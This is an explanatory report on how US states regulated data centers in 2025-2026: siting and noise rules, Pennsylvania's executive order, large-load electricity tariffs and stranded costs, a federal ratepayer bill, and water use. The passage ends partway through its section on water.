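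All 20 states have a law on electricity, ten have one on water, and six have one on location (California, Florida, South Dakota, Utah, Virginia and West Virginia). The location count is a matter of judgment. It includes Utah, where local officials must notify the state before approving a large data center, but not Oklahoma, where a developer must notify neighbors after buying land.

Individual laws follow the same pattern. Of the 30 that ION Analytics counted by mid-June, ten mainly protected households from higher electricity costs, ten concerned grid capacity and planning, five dealt with water or other environmental issues, and five dealt with taxes. Virginia passed six of the ten grid laws, so grid planning is less widespread among states than the total suggests.

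Rules on electricity have some political advantages over rules on water and siting. A rise in power rates affects households far from the data center, and every state already has a commission that regulates utilities. Water shortages are more local, and most legislatures have left land use to counties and cities. In 2025, the Center on Global Energy Policy found about 30 water bills, but only a few passed. Anderson and Stellato reached a similar conclusion in June 2026. Pennsylvania, New Jersey and California have enacted water requirements since then, so the gap between power and water rules is narrowing.

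### The gap between 20 and 30

The gap was wider in the second quarter, the period Data Center Watch counted. At the end of June, the list would have had 18 states, 12 fewer than Data Center Watch reported. Delaware and Pennsylvania had not yet enacted anything that meets the test, and California and New Jersey would have qualified only through 2025 laws that ordered studies of electricity costs.

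Laws missing from the list could explain part of the difference, but adding all five possible omissions would have raised the June total only to 23.

Orders and bills can account for the rest. Orders in Maine, New Mexico and Wyoming add three states to the 18, and bills that passed the New York and Vermont legislatures add two. Delaware and Pennsylvania, which had bills under consideration that quarter, add two more. Another seven are Georgia, Michigan, Missouri, New Hampshire, North Carolina, South Carolina and Wisconsin, where lawmakers had proposed moratoriums during the year. The total is then 32, close to Data Center Watch's figure, without counting states such as Colorado and Kansas, where other kinds of bills had failed.

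## What do the rules require about where a data center may be built?

Most state siting laws leave the choice of a data center's location to local officials and regulate how they decide. The enacted laws require developers to study noise, notify neighbors or negotiate with the host community. Minimum distances from homes and fixed decibel limits appear to exist only in bills that have not been enacted. Pennsylvania's main siting rule comes from its governor's executive order.

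### Distances and noise limits

A setback is a minimum distance between a building and a neighbor it might disturb. Local zoning codes commonly include setbacks, and many also limit noise. State lawmakers have proposed both for data centers. But *State-level data center acts 2026* (Debtwire Municipals, 2026), the list behind ION Analytics' June count, summarizes no 2026 law that includes a setback or a noise limit.

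One very strict bill in the South Dakota Legislature, which was not enacted, would have banned companies from opening data centers "within one mile of any residential area" starting July 1, 2026. It would also have limited continuous noise at the nearest residential property line to 45 decibels, about the level of a quiet office. Counties and towns could have set stricter siting rules but not looser ones. The bill would have put both limits in the state's nuisance law, which lets neighbors sue.

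A one-mile buffer around a single house lot covers about 2,000 acres. A buffer that size would leave plenty of sites in rural South Dakota but would probably exclude almost all of suburban northern Virginia.

Maryland's *House Bill 1534*, which is not among the enacted laws on Debtwire Municipals' list, was narrower. It would have required owners of data centers within 2,500 feet of a school's property to keep substations and high-voltage lines at least 1,000 feet from playgrounds and athletic fields. The data center itself could have been closer.

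### Virginia's site assessments

Virginia requires a noise study for new data centers that expect to draw 100 MW or more from their electric utility, but it sets no noise limit. Under the Code of Virginia's *Siting of data centers; site assessment* (2026), a locality "shall require that an applicant perform and submit a site assessment" before it approves a rezoning, special exception or special use permit. The applicant must examine how noise from the site would affect homes and schools within 500 feet of its boundary. The 500-foot distance defines the area of the study and is not a required setback.

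Local officials may also require the developer to study the project's effects on water, farmland, parks, historic sites and forests. The utility must describe the substations and transmission voltage the project needs. Officials then check the project against their long-term land-use plan and their noise and zoning ordinances.

The statute sets no fine. A developer must complete the study to get local approval, but officials may still approve a project whose study predicts a lot of noise if the project complies with local ordinances. The statute's last clause leaves existing local zoning authority unchanged.

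The rule applies only when a project needs a local vote, so a county that allows data centers by right doesn't have to require a study. Loudoun County brought more projects under the state rule when it ended by-right approval. The 100 MW threshold counts only power from a utility, so a campus that generates most of its own electricity could fall below it. Expansions of approved sites are exempt unless they add at least 100 MW.

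### Environmental review

In an environmental review, a developer or agency studies a project's likely effects before officials decide whether to approve it. A vetoed Vermont bill would have required one for every large data center. According to the Vermont Office of Legislative Counsel's *H.727 (Vetoed). Data centers; utilities; energy; land use; reporting* (2026), any data center able to use 20 MW or more would have needed a permit under Act 250, the state's land-use law, "without exception". Developers planning to take more than 150,000 gallons of surface water a day would have had to provide additional assessments. The bill would have covered both new sites and expansions.

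On May 29, 2026, the Vermont House failed to override Governor Phil Scott's veto. The vote was 83 to 52, short of the required two-thirds majority, according to the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to sustainable data center deployment* (2026).

Under California's new SB 887, as ArentFox Schiff described the bill in April, data centers that meet conditions on clean energy, water efficiency and community benefits can get faster review under the California Environmental Quality Act, the state's general environmental review law. Developers who don't meet the conditions go through the ordinary process.

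Virginia's HB 1266 directs the state's environmental agency to cover data centers when it updates its environmental justice guidance, with an emphasis on the combined effect of several pollution sources in one area, according to the National Caucus of Environmental Legislators. Illinois's pending POWER Act would go further by making developers assess those combined effects before they build near communities with heavy pollution burdens.

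### Notice, hearings and community agreements

Oklahoma's HB 2992 applies earlier in a project than Virginia's law. A company that buys land for a project of 75 MW or more must notify the adjoining landowners, the county commissioners and the state's utility commission within 60 days. Neighbors may learn of the project well before a zoning hearing, but they can't use the notice to stop the sale. Neither Debtwire Municipals nor the North Dakota Legislature mentions a penalty for missing the deadline.

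Utah's HB 76 requires local land-use authorities to issue notices about large data centers, and requires the companies to contact water providers and file a report before construction.

According to the North Dakota Legislature, Nebraska's LB 1010 requires the owner or operator of a data center to sign a community benefit agreement with the communities the data center affects. The agreement is a binding contract in which the company promises benefits such as road improvements or local jobs. The owner must also pay to dismantle the site when it closes.

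A pending Michigan proposal would enforce such a requirement by blocking approvals until the host community signs an agreement. Before then, local governments could not issue site plan approvals or permits, and the utility commission could not approve a grid connection.

Most conditional-use approvals already involve a local hearing. The New York Legislature's June 2026 bill would also require data center developers to hold at least one hearing in the host community, with 30 days' notice, and to disclose the project's expected energy use, water use and financial benefits.

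### Nondisclosure agreements

Developers often ask officials to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) before discussing a site. Secrecy can keep land prices down and hide plans from competitors, but residents may not learn who wants to build, or how much water and power the project needs, until late in the negotiations.

Delaware has the broadest ban among the laws and orders described here. Its *Senate Bill 312* (2026), which the National Association of Counties lists as enacted, binds state agencies and municipalities as well as counties. It applies to data centers able to use 100 MW or more, and officials must comply from the first discussions about a site.

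Florida's SB 484 is weaker. It does not ban NDAs between AI companies and state agencies, according to Florida Phoenix's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026). Development agreements become public after a 12-month exemption, possibly after the important local decisions have been made.

Other states have mostly failed to pass limits on nondisclosure agreements (NDAs). The North Dakota Legislature found that by July 2026, NDA bills had stalled in nine states, including Georgia, Illinois and Minnesota. Pending bills in Michigan and Ohio would fine officials up to $1,000 for signing an NDA, and Ohio's would also void the agreement. Voiding the agreement would probably matter more, because the fine is tiny compared with the value of a data center.

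### Pennsylvania's reporting law

Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro signed a data center reporting law on July 12 as part of the state budget. It is much narrower than his August executive order, which he described as the "strictest guardrails in the nation". The law applies to data centers with a peak demand above 10 MW, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Operators must send annual reports to the state's Department of Environmental Protection (DEP), with the first due by July 1, 2027. Operators that don't file face a fine of $10,000 a day until they do.

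The reports must break down electricity, natural gas and water use by month. Operators must also give their average hourly electricity use at peak load, their highest daily water demand, and a forecast of total energy and water use for the next year. They must name their energy and water sources and say how much water goes to cooling. The public can read the reports, and DEP must publish a yearly summary of trends with recommendations, according to ESG Dive. The statute doesn't limit how much power or water a data center uses.

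### Pennsylvania's executive order

The Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Executive Order 2026-05* (2026) gives developers of data centers above 25 MW two ways to get permits from the state's Department of Environmental Protection, such as those for air pollution. A developer can sign a legally binding agreement to meet the governor's standards, known as the GRID requirements, or decline and face a slower process. The order took effect on August 18 and stays in force until a governor amends or withdraws it.

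| Stage | Developer who signs | Developer who declines |
|---|---|---|
| Before applying | Notifies DEP of the project, meets with its staff and signs the agreement | No agreement or meeting |
| Start of DEP review | As each application arrives | After all local approvals and any required water or wastewater authorization |
| Release of permits | One by one, after all local approvals | After DEP has reviewed every application for the project |
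| State programs that promise timely decisions | Included, but the clock starts after local approvals | Excluded |
| Sales tax exemption for equipment | Available if the project meets the requirements | Unavailable unless the project meets the requirements |

Developers who sign must pay the full cost of the new power plants, lines and other infrastructure their project needs. They must also hold public meetings early enough for residents to influence major design decisions, hire and train local workers, and conserve water. According to McGuireWoods, by 2027, 10 percent of their power must come from clean sources that can run on demand, rising to 32 percent by 2035.

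In Pennsylvania, the developer must also offer the host community a benefit agreement. The agreement can cover noise, lighting, traffic and emergency response, according to Morgan Lewis' *Governor Shapiro Issues Executive Order Imposing New Requirements for Data Centers* (2026). Noise limits may therefore come from a negotiated contract rather than a statewide decibel figure.

DEP enforces these commitments through penalties in the agreement and, where the law allows, permit conditions. Neighbors can't sue the state for failing to follow the order, because it creates no rights that private parties can enforce.

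Not every project has to meet the requirements. The Pennsylvania Governor's Office said in *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply* (2026) that DEP would evaluate applications only from developers who had made a binding commitment, but the order allows others to apply on slower terms. Spotlight PA's *Bad actors can still skirt Shapiro's new data center rules* (2026) makes the same point in its headline.

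Developers could still have a strong incentive to sign, because those who decline must finish the local process before DEP starts its review, which could add months to a project. But a developer that doesn't need the tax exemption might prefer the delay to paying for a new power plant.

Some of the order's power provisions only instruct Shapiro's energy counsel to lobby. The counsel must urge the state's utility commission to make utilities cut power to data centers before other customers in an emergency, unless the data centers have secured enough new supply for their whole demand. The counsel must also press for rules that charge data centers for their grid connections and for new power plants that the regional grid operator secures on their behalf. DLA Piper's *Pennsylvania Executive Order establishes state compliance framework for data center development* (2026) lists paying for grid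 connections among data centers' obligations, but the order leaves that decision to the commission for developers who haven't signed the agreement.

Several provisions apply to data centers of any size. The order removes data centers from the state's fast-track permit program and bars agencies under the governor from signing nondisclosure agreements about them. Local governments can still sign them, as DLA Piper notes. DEP must keep a public map of proposed projects and examine whether backup generators need stricter pollution rules.

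The order could affect most of Pennsylvania's proposed data centers. Public databases listed more than 100 projects in August, but only 15 or 20 (the governor's documents differ) had applied for any DEP permit, and only five had every permit they needed for their first phase. The new process covers applications filed after August 18, so it will apply to most of the projects that had not yet applied, if they are large enough and go ahead.

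Shapiro's order may not survive a lawsuit. DLA Piper warns that it is open to challenge because it changes the state's permit criteria without an act of the legislature. The order cites a state planning law that allows agencies to rely on local plans and zoning when they review permits. That law supports the requirement for local approval better than it supports the conditions on energy and hiring.

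### Are Pennsylvania's rules the strictest?

The Next Web's *Pennsylvania just made itself one of the hardest US states* calls Shapiro's phrase "a governor's characterisation rather than a finding". When he used it, New York's pause on state permits was already stricter for the largest projects, because developers in Pennsylvania can still get permits by either route.

Delaware passed stricter electricity rules eight days later. WHYY's *Delaware governor signs legislation that aims to make data centers* (2026) reports that large data centers there must pay a separate, higher rate, reduce their use when demand peaks and, over ten years, generate their own power in line with the state's clean-energy standards. Because these rules are statutes, a new governor can't withdraw them, and a developer can't avoid them by accepting a slower permit.

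South Dakota's cost rules start at 10 MW, so they apply to smaller data centers than Pennsylvania's order does. Tennessee's law requires the owner of any existing or proposed data center to pay the full cost of the infrastructure it needs.

Pennsylvania's order comes closer to a siting rule than Virginia's required study or Oklahoma's required letter to the neighbors. It withholds state permits from any data center above 25 MW until the project has all its local approvals. Developers already needed local zoning approval to build, so McGuireWoods somewhat overstates the change when it says the order effectively gives communities a veto and may work as a moratorium in many places. The order does prevent developers from collecting state permits while the local decision is pending and then using them to argue that a project is safe or inevitable.

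Among states that have not paused development, Pennsylvania may have the broadest set of conditions on where data centers can be built, though its rules as a whole are not the strictest in the country.

### The case for and against state siting standards

States regulate electricity more than location partly because of how utility regulation and zoning developed. A utility may serve dozens of counties, so no single county can set its rates. Zoning has long been local because zoning decisions mostly affect one piece of land and its neighbors, and few states have an agency that could take it over. Vermont is an exception, having reviewed large developments under Act 250 since 1970.

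Local officials also tend to defend this power, and legislators often side with them. The new laws in Florida and South Dakota protect local authority over data centers, including the power to refuse them.

Supporters of state standards argue that many local governments can't manage data center projects alone. The National Caucus of Environmental Legislators notes that local governments may have little authority or guidance on siting them. A rural county may have one planner, or none, to check a noise study that a large company commissioned. Without a statewide minimum, a developer can also look for the county with the weakest rules, and residents of the next county may hear the noise without having a say in the decision. Uniform rules would help developers too, because they could design for one set of requirements.

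Opponents argue that a statewide rule can't fit every place. Dave Sanko, who heads Pennsylvania's association of township supervisors, said local officials understand their area's geography and emergency services and answer to its residents. A state standard can also weaken local protections if it bars communities from setting stricter rules. Companies may also find it easier to lobby one legislature than hundreds of townships.

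A state minimum distance that local governments may exceed, like the one in South Dakota's failed bill, would avoid that loss of control, but it would still be hard to choose a distance that suits both farmland and suburbs. A required noise study is easier to apply everywhere, though it does little for a county with no noise ordinance to compare the results with.

Pennsylvania's order directs a state agency to publish advice for local governments on zoning and community benefit agreements, but it doesn't set their rules. John Smith, a commissioner in Hampden Township, which already had a data center ordinance, welcomed the order as another layer of protection that left decisions local. A Senate bill would have let townships without a data center ordinance delay new applications for up to 18 months while they wrote one, but it never reached a floor vote, according to the Altoona Mirror (2026).

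## What do the rules require about electricity?

Most state electricity rules for data centers are meant to keep other customers from paying for equipment that a utility builds mainly for one data center. They usually do this through a large-load tariff, which commits the data center to a long contract and a minimum monthly payment. Texas can also cut a data center's power when the grid is short of electricity, and several states collect reports on how much electricity data centers use.

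### How the costs reach other customers

A utility recovers the cost of a new substation or power plant over several decades, while a data center company can change its plans in months. Suppose a utility spends $200 million on lines and a substation for one campus and plans to recover it in equal yearly amounts over 30 years. If the campus opens two years late, the utility must pay for the equipment during those years without any sales from it. If the company builds only half the campus, sales never reach the planned level. If the campus closes after eight years, about $147 million is still unpaid. Regulators call that amount a stranded cost, and unless a contract says otherwise, the utility will usually ask to collect it from its remaining customers.

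Costs can also shift when a data center does what it promised. Suppose a system has 1,000 MW of demand and costs $10 a month per kilowatt. A new data center needs another 150 MW, and the plants to serve it cost $20 a month per kilowatt. If the utility averages the two costs, as utilities traditionally have, everyone pays $11.30 per kilowatt, which is 13 percent more than existing customers paid before. If the system has spare capacity and can serve the data center for $5 a month per kilowatt, everyone pays $9.35.

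In Oregon, the Citizens' Utility Board (CUB), which represents residential customers, argued against Portland General Electric (PGE), a utility with about 963,000 customers. In its *Opening Brief*, CUB argued that spreading costs becomes a subsidy when a single class of customers causes the growth, and that residential rates "would not be as high" without it.

Before Oregon changed its rules, PGE's data centers paid about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and households close to 20, according to a utility watchdog group cited in *Portland General Electric's data center customers to pay more for electricity* (Samayoa, 2026). Data centers take power in bulk, at high voltage and at a steady rate, so each kilowatt-hour costs less to deliver to them than to a house, and the gap doesn't prove a subsidy. CUB's point about who pays for growth is stronger than the price comparison.

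### How a large-load tariff works

Oregon's governor signed HB 3546, known as the POWER Act, on June 16, 2025, according to Plural Policy's *HB 3546* (2025). The Oregon Public Utility Commission's *Order No. 26-154* (2026) applied the act to Portland General Electric (PGE) in May 2026, which resulted in a tariff.

A tariff first sets a size threshold. Oregon's law covers data centers that use, or are able to use, 20 MW or more, so a half-empty building can qualify. PGE's tariff also covers landlords whose tenants run the computers. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 132* (2025) covers any request for new service expected to reach 100 MW within five years, which makes the rules harder to avoid by starting small.

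Maryland adds a test of how steadily the customer uses power. A load factor is average use divided by peak use, so a data center that peaks at 200 MW and averages 150 MW has a load factor of 75 percent. The state's 2025 law, SB 937, covered customers of at least 100 MW with a load factor above 80 percent, so it would not have applied to the data center in this example (Maryland Department of Legislative Services, *Fiscal and Policy Note*, 2025). Maryland lowered both thresholds in 2026, to 25 MW and 60 percent. The purpose was to cover more small data centers, according to *Every Single Thing in Maryland's Utility RELIEF Act of 2026*, a guide by the environmental group CCAN Action Fund.

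Customers above the threshold go into a separate class so that regulators can work out what the class costs to serve and set its prices accordingly. Oregon's law lets the commission either charge the class in proportion to the costs it causes or assign costs directly to an individual data center. For PGE, the commission changed the old averaging method. Moser and Stevens (2026), in *POWER Act Implementation*, describe two adjustments that charge more to the classes that have grown recently, one for the cost of new plants and transmission lines and the other for the cost of power itself.

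Oregon also requires data centers to sign contracts of at least ten years, and Portland General Electric's terms run from ten to 30 years depending on the customer's size. In Maryland, a developer must pay any fee for a study of the capacity it needs and own the site or hold exclusive rights to it before signing a contract. These conditions discourage requests from developers who have no land and may never build. Maryland's regulators must also consider a ramp period, which is a schedule for how fast the customer's demand will grow.

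Under its contract, a PGE data center pays for at least 90 percent of the transmission and generation capacity it reserved, even if it uses less. It also pays a flat charge that covers the full cost of expanding the local distribution system, and a penalty if it draws more power than its contract allows. The minimum payment and the penalty give companies good reason to request the amount of power they expect to use.

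A minimum payment is worth little if the customer goes bankrupt, and the company that signs a data center's electricity contract may own little besides the site. Collateral covers that risk and can be a cash deposit, a bank's promise to pay or a guarantee from a parent company. Maryland's regulators must consider whether a proposed tariff includes a collateral requirement, and Texas requires large-load customers to show that they have financial backing.

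A data center that leaves PGE's system before its contract ends must pay an exit fee, made up of its minimum charges for the rest of the contract and the value of the distribution equipment PGE built for it.

Oregon's clean-energy law adds another condition to PGE's tariff. Before connecting a data center, the utility must check whether the extra demand would cause it to miss the state's emissions targets. If so, the data center must wait until PGE has enough clean power. The data center can move ahead in the queue by signing a contract for a specific clean power source and paying the full cost.

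### A site that uses less than it reserved

Suppose a data center contracts for 150 MW but uses only 90 MW, and the utility charges $15 a month for each kilowatt of transmission and generation capacity. The $15 price is an example, but the 90 percent minimum comes from PGE's tariff.

| Minimum payment | Capacity billed | Monthly charge | Unpaid share of the 150 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 MW | $1.35 million | $900,000 |
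| 80 percent | 120 MW | $1.8 million | $450,000 |
| 90 percent | 135 MW | $2.025 million | $225,000 |

The last column shows how much the utility would still have to recover each month if it had built for the full 150 MW. It might sell some of the unused capacity. If it can't, other customers could have to pay, so even a 90 percent minimum leaves them with some risk.

The exit fee matters more in a serious failure. If the company left with six years remaining on its contract, it would owe about $146 million from the 90 percent minimum alone. Collecting that much from a failed company would depend on the collateral.

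PGE data centers with at least 100 MW of allocated capacity also pay a surcharge of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Running steadily at 90 MW, this site would pay a surcharge of about $657,000 a month, or $7.9 million a year.

### Who sets the terms

State legislatures have mostly written the goal into law and left the numbers to utilities and their regulators. The table compares six laws.

| Law | Who is covered | What the statute sets | What it leaves to others |
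|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon HB 3546 (2025) | Data centers of 20 MW or more | Separate class, ten-year contract, some minimum payment | Commission sets the minimum percentage |
| Minnesota HF 16 (2025) | "Very large" customers | Class must bear all its costs | Commission defines the class and approves terms |
| Maryland SB 937 (2025), amended in 2026 | 25 MW or more, load factor above 60 percent | List of protections to consider | Utilities propose terms and the commission rules on them |
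| Utah SB 132 (2025) | New demand of 100 MW within five years | Utility review and a route to other suppliers | Customers and suppliers negotiate contracts |
| South Dakota SB 135 (2026) | 10 MW or more | Data centers pay the costs they cause | Utilities write the rules |
| Alabama SB 270 (2026) | Data centers with contracts of 150 MW or more | Contracts must cover new infrastructure | Commission reviews contracts |

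Oregon's statute goes furthest in dictating contract terms, but it applies only to investor-owned utilities, so it doesn't cover a data center that buys power from a cooperative or a city utility. Maryland's law is less prescriptive about contract terms but covers more types of utilities. Investor-owned utilities and cooperatives had to propose large-load tariffs by September 1, 2026, and city utilities must propose one when a large customer applies.

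Oregon's law, *HB 3546*, expires on January 2, 2035, before a ten-year contract signed in 2026 would end. Contracts in force then should still bind the companies that signed them, but the legislature would need to renew the law to impose the same duties on new data centers.

Minnesota gives its commission until December 15, 2026, to decide who counts as a very large customer. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Service to Very Large Customers* (2025), when the commission reviews a contract or tariff, it must try to keep all the costs of the very large customer class within that class, protect other customers from the risk of paying stranded costs, and ensure that the utility meets the state's clean-energy standards without asking for a delay. Existing agreements are exempt, even when the parties renew them, and so are very large customers that have taken service since before 2020.

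Under the same Minnesota law, large data centers that pay a new annual fee don't have to contribute to their utility's energy conservation program, according to the Minnesota House Research Department summary. The utility can also exclude its sales to them when it calculates how much energy it must save. The fee ranges from $2 million to $5 million, depending on peak demand, and funds energy programs for low-income households. It would be smaller than the surcharge on the 90 MW site in the example above.

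Utah's main electric utility, Rocky Mountain Power, normally has a duty to serve customers who ask for power. Under SB 132, it has 90 days to decide whether it can serve a large new load without significant investment, according to Latitude Media's *Utah is taking a different approach to new data center load*. If it can't, the data center may find its own supply, either on the grid or entirely separate from it. If the utility doesn't build the plant, the developer bears the financial risk instead of households, although a private gas plant can still bring noise and air pollution to the neighbors.

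South Dakota's SB 135 requires utilities to make data centers pay their costs "even if the project is halted" or needs less power than expected, according to the National Caucus of Environmental Legislators. This is almost exactly the stranded-cost problem, but the requirement leaves open how a utility will secure the payment.

Idaho and Oklahoma also joined this group in 2026. Idaho's HB 911 governs power contracts for large loads, and NCSL lists it among its main examples of laws meant to keep unrelated customers from paying connection costs. Oklahoma's HB 2992, which also has a rule on notifying neighbors, calls for separate rates for large loads.

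California's new SB 886 may have some of the strictest terms. When ArentFox Schiff described the bill in April, five months before the governor signed it, it applied to data centers starting at 25 MW. It required on-site storage and participation in a program to cut demand, and it charged an exit fee to any data center that left within 15 years.

### Curtailment in Texas and Virginia

A data center is much cheaper to serve if it can use less grid power during the few hours of highest demand. It can do this by delaying some computing, moving it to another site, or switching to batteries or generators.

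Under Texas's SB 6, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the state's main grid operator, can require that customers of 75 MW or more in its region be disconnected in a grid emergency. The law also makes developers pay for connection studies and grid upgrades and prove that they control the site. These standing rules are separate from the pause on grid connections that Governor Greg Abbott ordered in August 2026.

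In Virginia, HB 284 and its companion SB 371 require utilities to offer large customers a voluntary flexibility program, which the state commission must approve and oversee. Data centers will join only if the savings exceed the value of the computing they give up, which could be hard to achieve when demand for AI is high. Companies with work they can postpone will find it easier to take part.

Emergency powers mainly protect against blackouts. They lower household bills only if planners can count on the cuts and build less as a result. A voluntary program could save more money if customers commit to reducing demand whenever the grid nears its limit, because the utility could then plan for a lower peak.

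Verrus, a data center developer, wanted Oregon to reward that kind of commitment with a separate rate. To qualify, a site would have to be able to cut its demand by 20 MW or a quarter of its peak, whichever was greater, so a site with a 150 MW peak would have to be able to cut 37.5 MW. A site that failed to make the promised cuts would return to the ordinary rate for at least three years. PGE replied that there was too little information to create such a rate and asked to study the idea in its next rate case.

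Curtailment can also move pollution closer to homes if data centers respond by running diesel generators. A 2026 Illinois law sets emission standards for diesel backup generators and restricts them to emergencies, so a data center there may need batteries or flexible computing to join a voluntary curtailment program.

### Energy reports

Texas's SB 6 requires large electricity customers to disclose duplicate requests for power. Developers often approach several utilities about one project, which can make demand look larger than it is. If a company requests 300 MW from each of three utilities but plans to build only one data center, the utilities' combined forecasts include 900 MW of demand for a 300 MW project. Utilities need to know how much power data centers will use before they can decide what to build.

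Maryland's utility commission must create a registry and a process for registering new and expanded connections by January 1, 2027, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026). The commission must also offer a voluntary program that rates large customers' clean power supplies, with benefits for customers that earn a gold or platinum rating.

Other states require reports on the electricity that data centers already use. Nebraska's LB 1010 requires annual energy and water reports to a state agency and a legislative committee, and New Jersey and Pennsylvania have similar reporting laws. NCSL says such reports may also cover where the power comes from and the site's power usage effectiveness, its total electricity use divided by the amount its computers use. A score of 1.5 means that cooling and other equipment use half as much electricity as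 the computers.

Oregon's regulatory commission must report to lawmakers every two years on how data centers are affecting electricity demand. The report is a summary, so residents may learn less about a particular site from it than they would from a report by the site's operator.

These reporting duties don't lower bills directly, but they could help regulators spot inflated forecasts before utilities spend money based on them. Registries of future projects are especially useful for this, because an annual report on last year's use comes too late to keep a utility from building an unnecessary substation.

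### Do the rules protect households?

On July 8, 2026, PGE's average rates rose 29 percent for data centers and fell 1.3 percent for households, according to the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *PUC approves PGE rate updates resulting in higher bills for data centers* (2026). Rates fell 2.1 percent for commercial customers and 1.4 percent for other industrial customers. A typical household saves $1.91 a month.

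The commission had already decided in other cases how much PGE could collect. In this case, it decided how to divide that amount among customers, so the savings came from moving costs to data centers, not from spending less on the grid. Even after a 29 percent increase, a data center that had paid 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would pay a little over 10 cents, about half the household price.

This is good evidence that a separate class can move costs away from households, but it is little help in judging minimum payments and exit fees, which matter only after a data center shrinks or leaves. The commission's chair, Letha Tawney, described the change as "getting ahead of a bigger issue." The savings could be much larger than $1.91 if the tariff keeps PGE from building plants that nobody uses, but it will take years to find out.

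The PGE order also covers only one utility in Oregon. The commission was still considering a similar tariff for Pacific Power when it issued the order, with a decision due in October. Savings could be smaller elsewhere if the terms are weaker or there are fewer data centers.

State tariffs also don't cover some costs. Very large customers competing for limited power and equipment can raise prices for everyone, including customers of other utilities. The Oregon Public Utility Commission's *Oregon PUC Approves New Rate Structure to Protect Customers* (2026) gives this as the reason for the 1-cent surcharge, which will fund efficiency upgrades and other help for households that struggle with energy bills. Maryland charges data centers $1,000 per megawatt for similar purposes. These payments compensate some households but don't prevent the price increase.

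### The industry's objections

Data center companies have accepted much of this in principle. Amazon and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, joined PGE, consumer advocates and environmental groups in the settlement that created Oregon's new class. Argus Media quotes the coalition's chief executive, Josh Levi, as saying "We are committed to paying the full cost of the energy we use," but what that cost includes is a harder question.

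Technology companies have argued in Congress that data centers should get the same treatment as other large power users, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*. The argument is fair about the risk from any one customer, since a steel mill can also close early and leave a utility with an expensive substation. In response to this objection, Oregon's commission said that data centers make familiar risks much larger because their requests are unusually large and arrive unusually quickly.

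Other industries have tried to avoid the new rules. An alliance of large industrial customers asked Oregon's commission to limit its case to data centers, saying data centers caused most of the recent growth in demand from customers on PGE's industrial rates. The commission refused and changed some terms for other large customers too. Including other large customers seems better for contract terms, since an abandoned substation costs the same whichever type of customer abandons it. A separate class for data centers still makes sense where they cause most of the growth.

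Operators of flexible data centers have a different complaint. If a site can reliably cut its demand at the busiest times, charging it as if it always ran at full power makes it pay for equipment the grid may not need. PGE's answer about missing information is reasonable for a new rate but weaker as a permanent answer, because the utility could test whether customers cut their use when asked. Oregon's rules do encourage flexibility in the queue for new connections.

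Some groups wanted stricter rules in Oregon. The Columbia River Inter-Tribal Fish Commission, which represents tribes with treaty fishing rights, asked for stronger cost protections, standards for how data centers affect the grid, and talks between utilities and tribes about effects on tribal resources.

### The federal bill

In September 2026, the US House of Representatives passed the Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340), which would push every state to consider similar rules. The bill would add a standard for data centers to a 1978 federal law on utility regulation. State regulators would have to begin considering the standard within a year of enactment and finish within two, but they could reject it.

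The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), a draft amendment, says a data center's rates should recover the "full, incremental cost" of the power plants and lines needed to serve it. Incremental cost is the added spending the data center causes. In the earlier example, the data center would pay $20 a month per kilowatt for its new supply, and existing customers would pay $10 instead of $11.30.

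The original bill covered any customer with a peak demand of 100 MW or more. The committee narrowed it to data centers, and groups representing other heavy users, including the American Iron and Steel Institute, dropped their objections. E&E News' *House committee approves data center energy bill* reports that the committee approved it 52 to 0. The full House passed it 417 to 3 on September 16, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). The Data Center Coalition supported the bill.

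The bill would write into law parts of President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary agreement that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta joined in March. More than 300 companies and utilities have signed it. Neither the pledge nor the bill would force a state to change its rates.

Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the Senate energy committee, blocked an attempt to pass the House-passed bill without a recorded vote, saying the bill didn't go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026). Heinrich has proposed requiring large customers to pay for the grid infrastructure they need, in exchange for reliable transmission service.

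The Senate voted 57 to 43 on September 30 to take up the House bill, but the motion failed because it needed 60 votes. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) reports that four Democrats voted for the motion. Majority Leader John Thune accused the other Democrats of denying Republicans a win before an election. Minority Leader Charles Schumer called the bill "toothless" and said Democrats wanted a law requiring data centers to cover their own costs.

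Schumer is right that the bill would not guarantee lower electricity bills. It could still matter in states where regulators have not examined the issue, because regulators there would have to open a case, and consumer groups could argue for a tariff. It would change little in states such as Oregon and Maryland. *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) reports that ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm, expected the bill to "largely reinforce" a change already under way in the states. Allison Clements, a former member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), also expected its direct effect to be limited.

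FERC is working separately on connections to the high-voltage grid, where states have less authority. In June 2026, it ordered six regional grid operators to propose changes to how they handle large loads.

News coverage through early December shows no further Senate action on H.R. 9340. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

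## What do the rules require about water?

Most state water rules for data centers require operators to report their expected or actual water use. Florida and Minnesota also attach conditions to large water permits, and Idaho and Oklahoma restrict cooling that consumes water from certain sources. None of the enacted laws that Anderson and Stellato quote in their University of Colorado survey sets a statewide maximum in gallons.

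### National totals and local supplies

According to Anderson and Stellato, US data centers used 17.4 billion gallons of water on site in 2023, three times as much as in 2014, and researchers expect that to reach 32.8 billion by 2028. Generating electricity for data centers consumed another 211 billion gallons in 2023, about twice Nevada's yearly share of the Colorado River. In *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble*, Gaster (2026) also puts this indirect use at more than ten times direct use, but adds that data centers account for a very small fraction of US water consumption.

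Data centers can strain the water supply of a town that depends on one river or a few wells, even though their share of national water use is small. In 2025, Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, consumed roughly 550 million gallons of water, nearly 40 percent of the city's total consumptive use. That amount is equal to about 3 percent of what all US data centers used on site in 2023.

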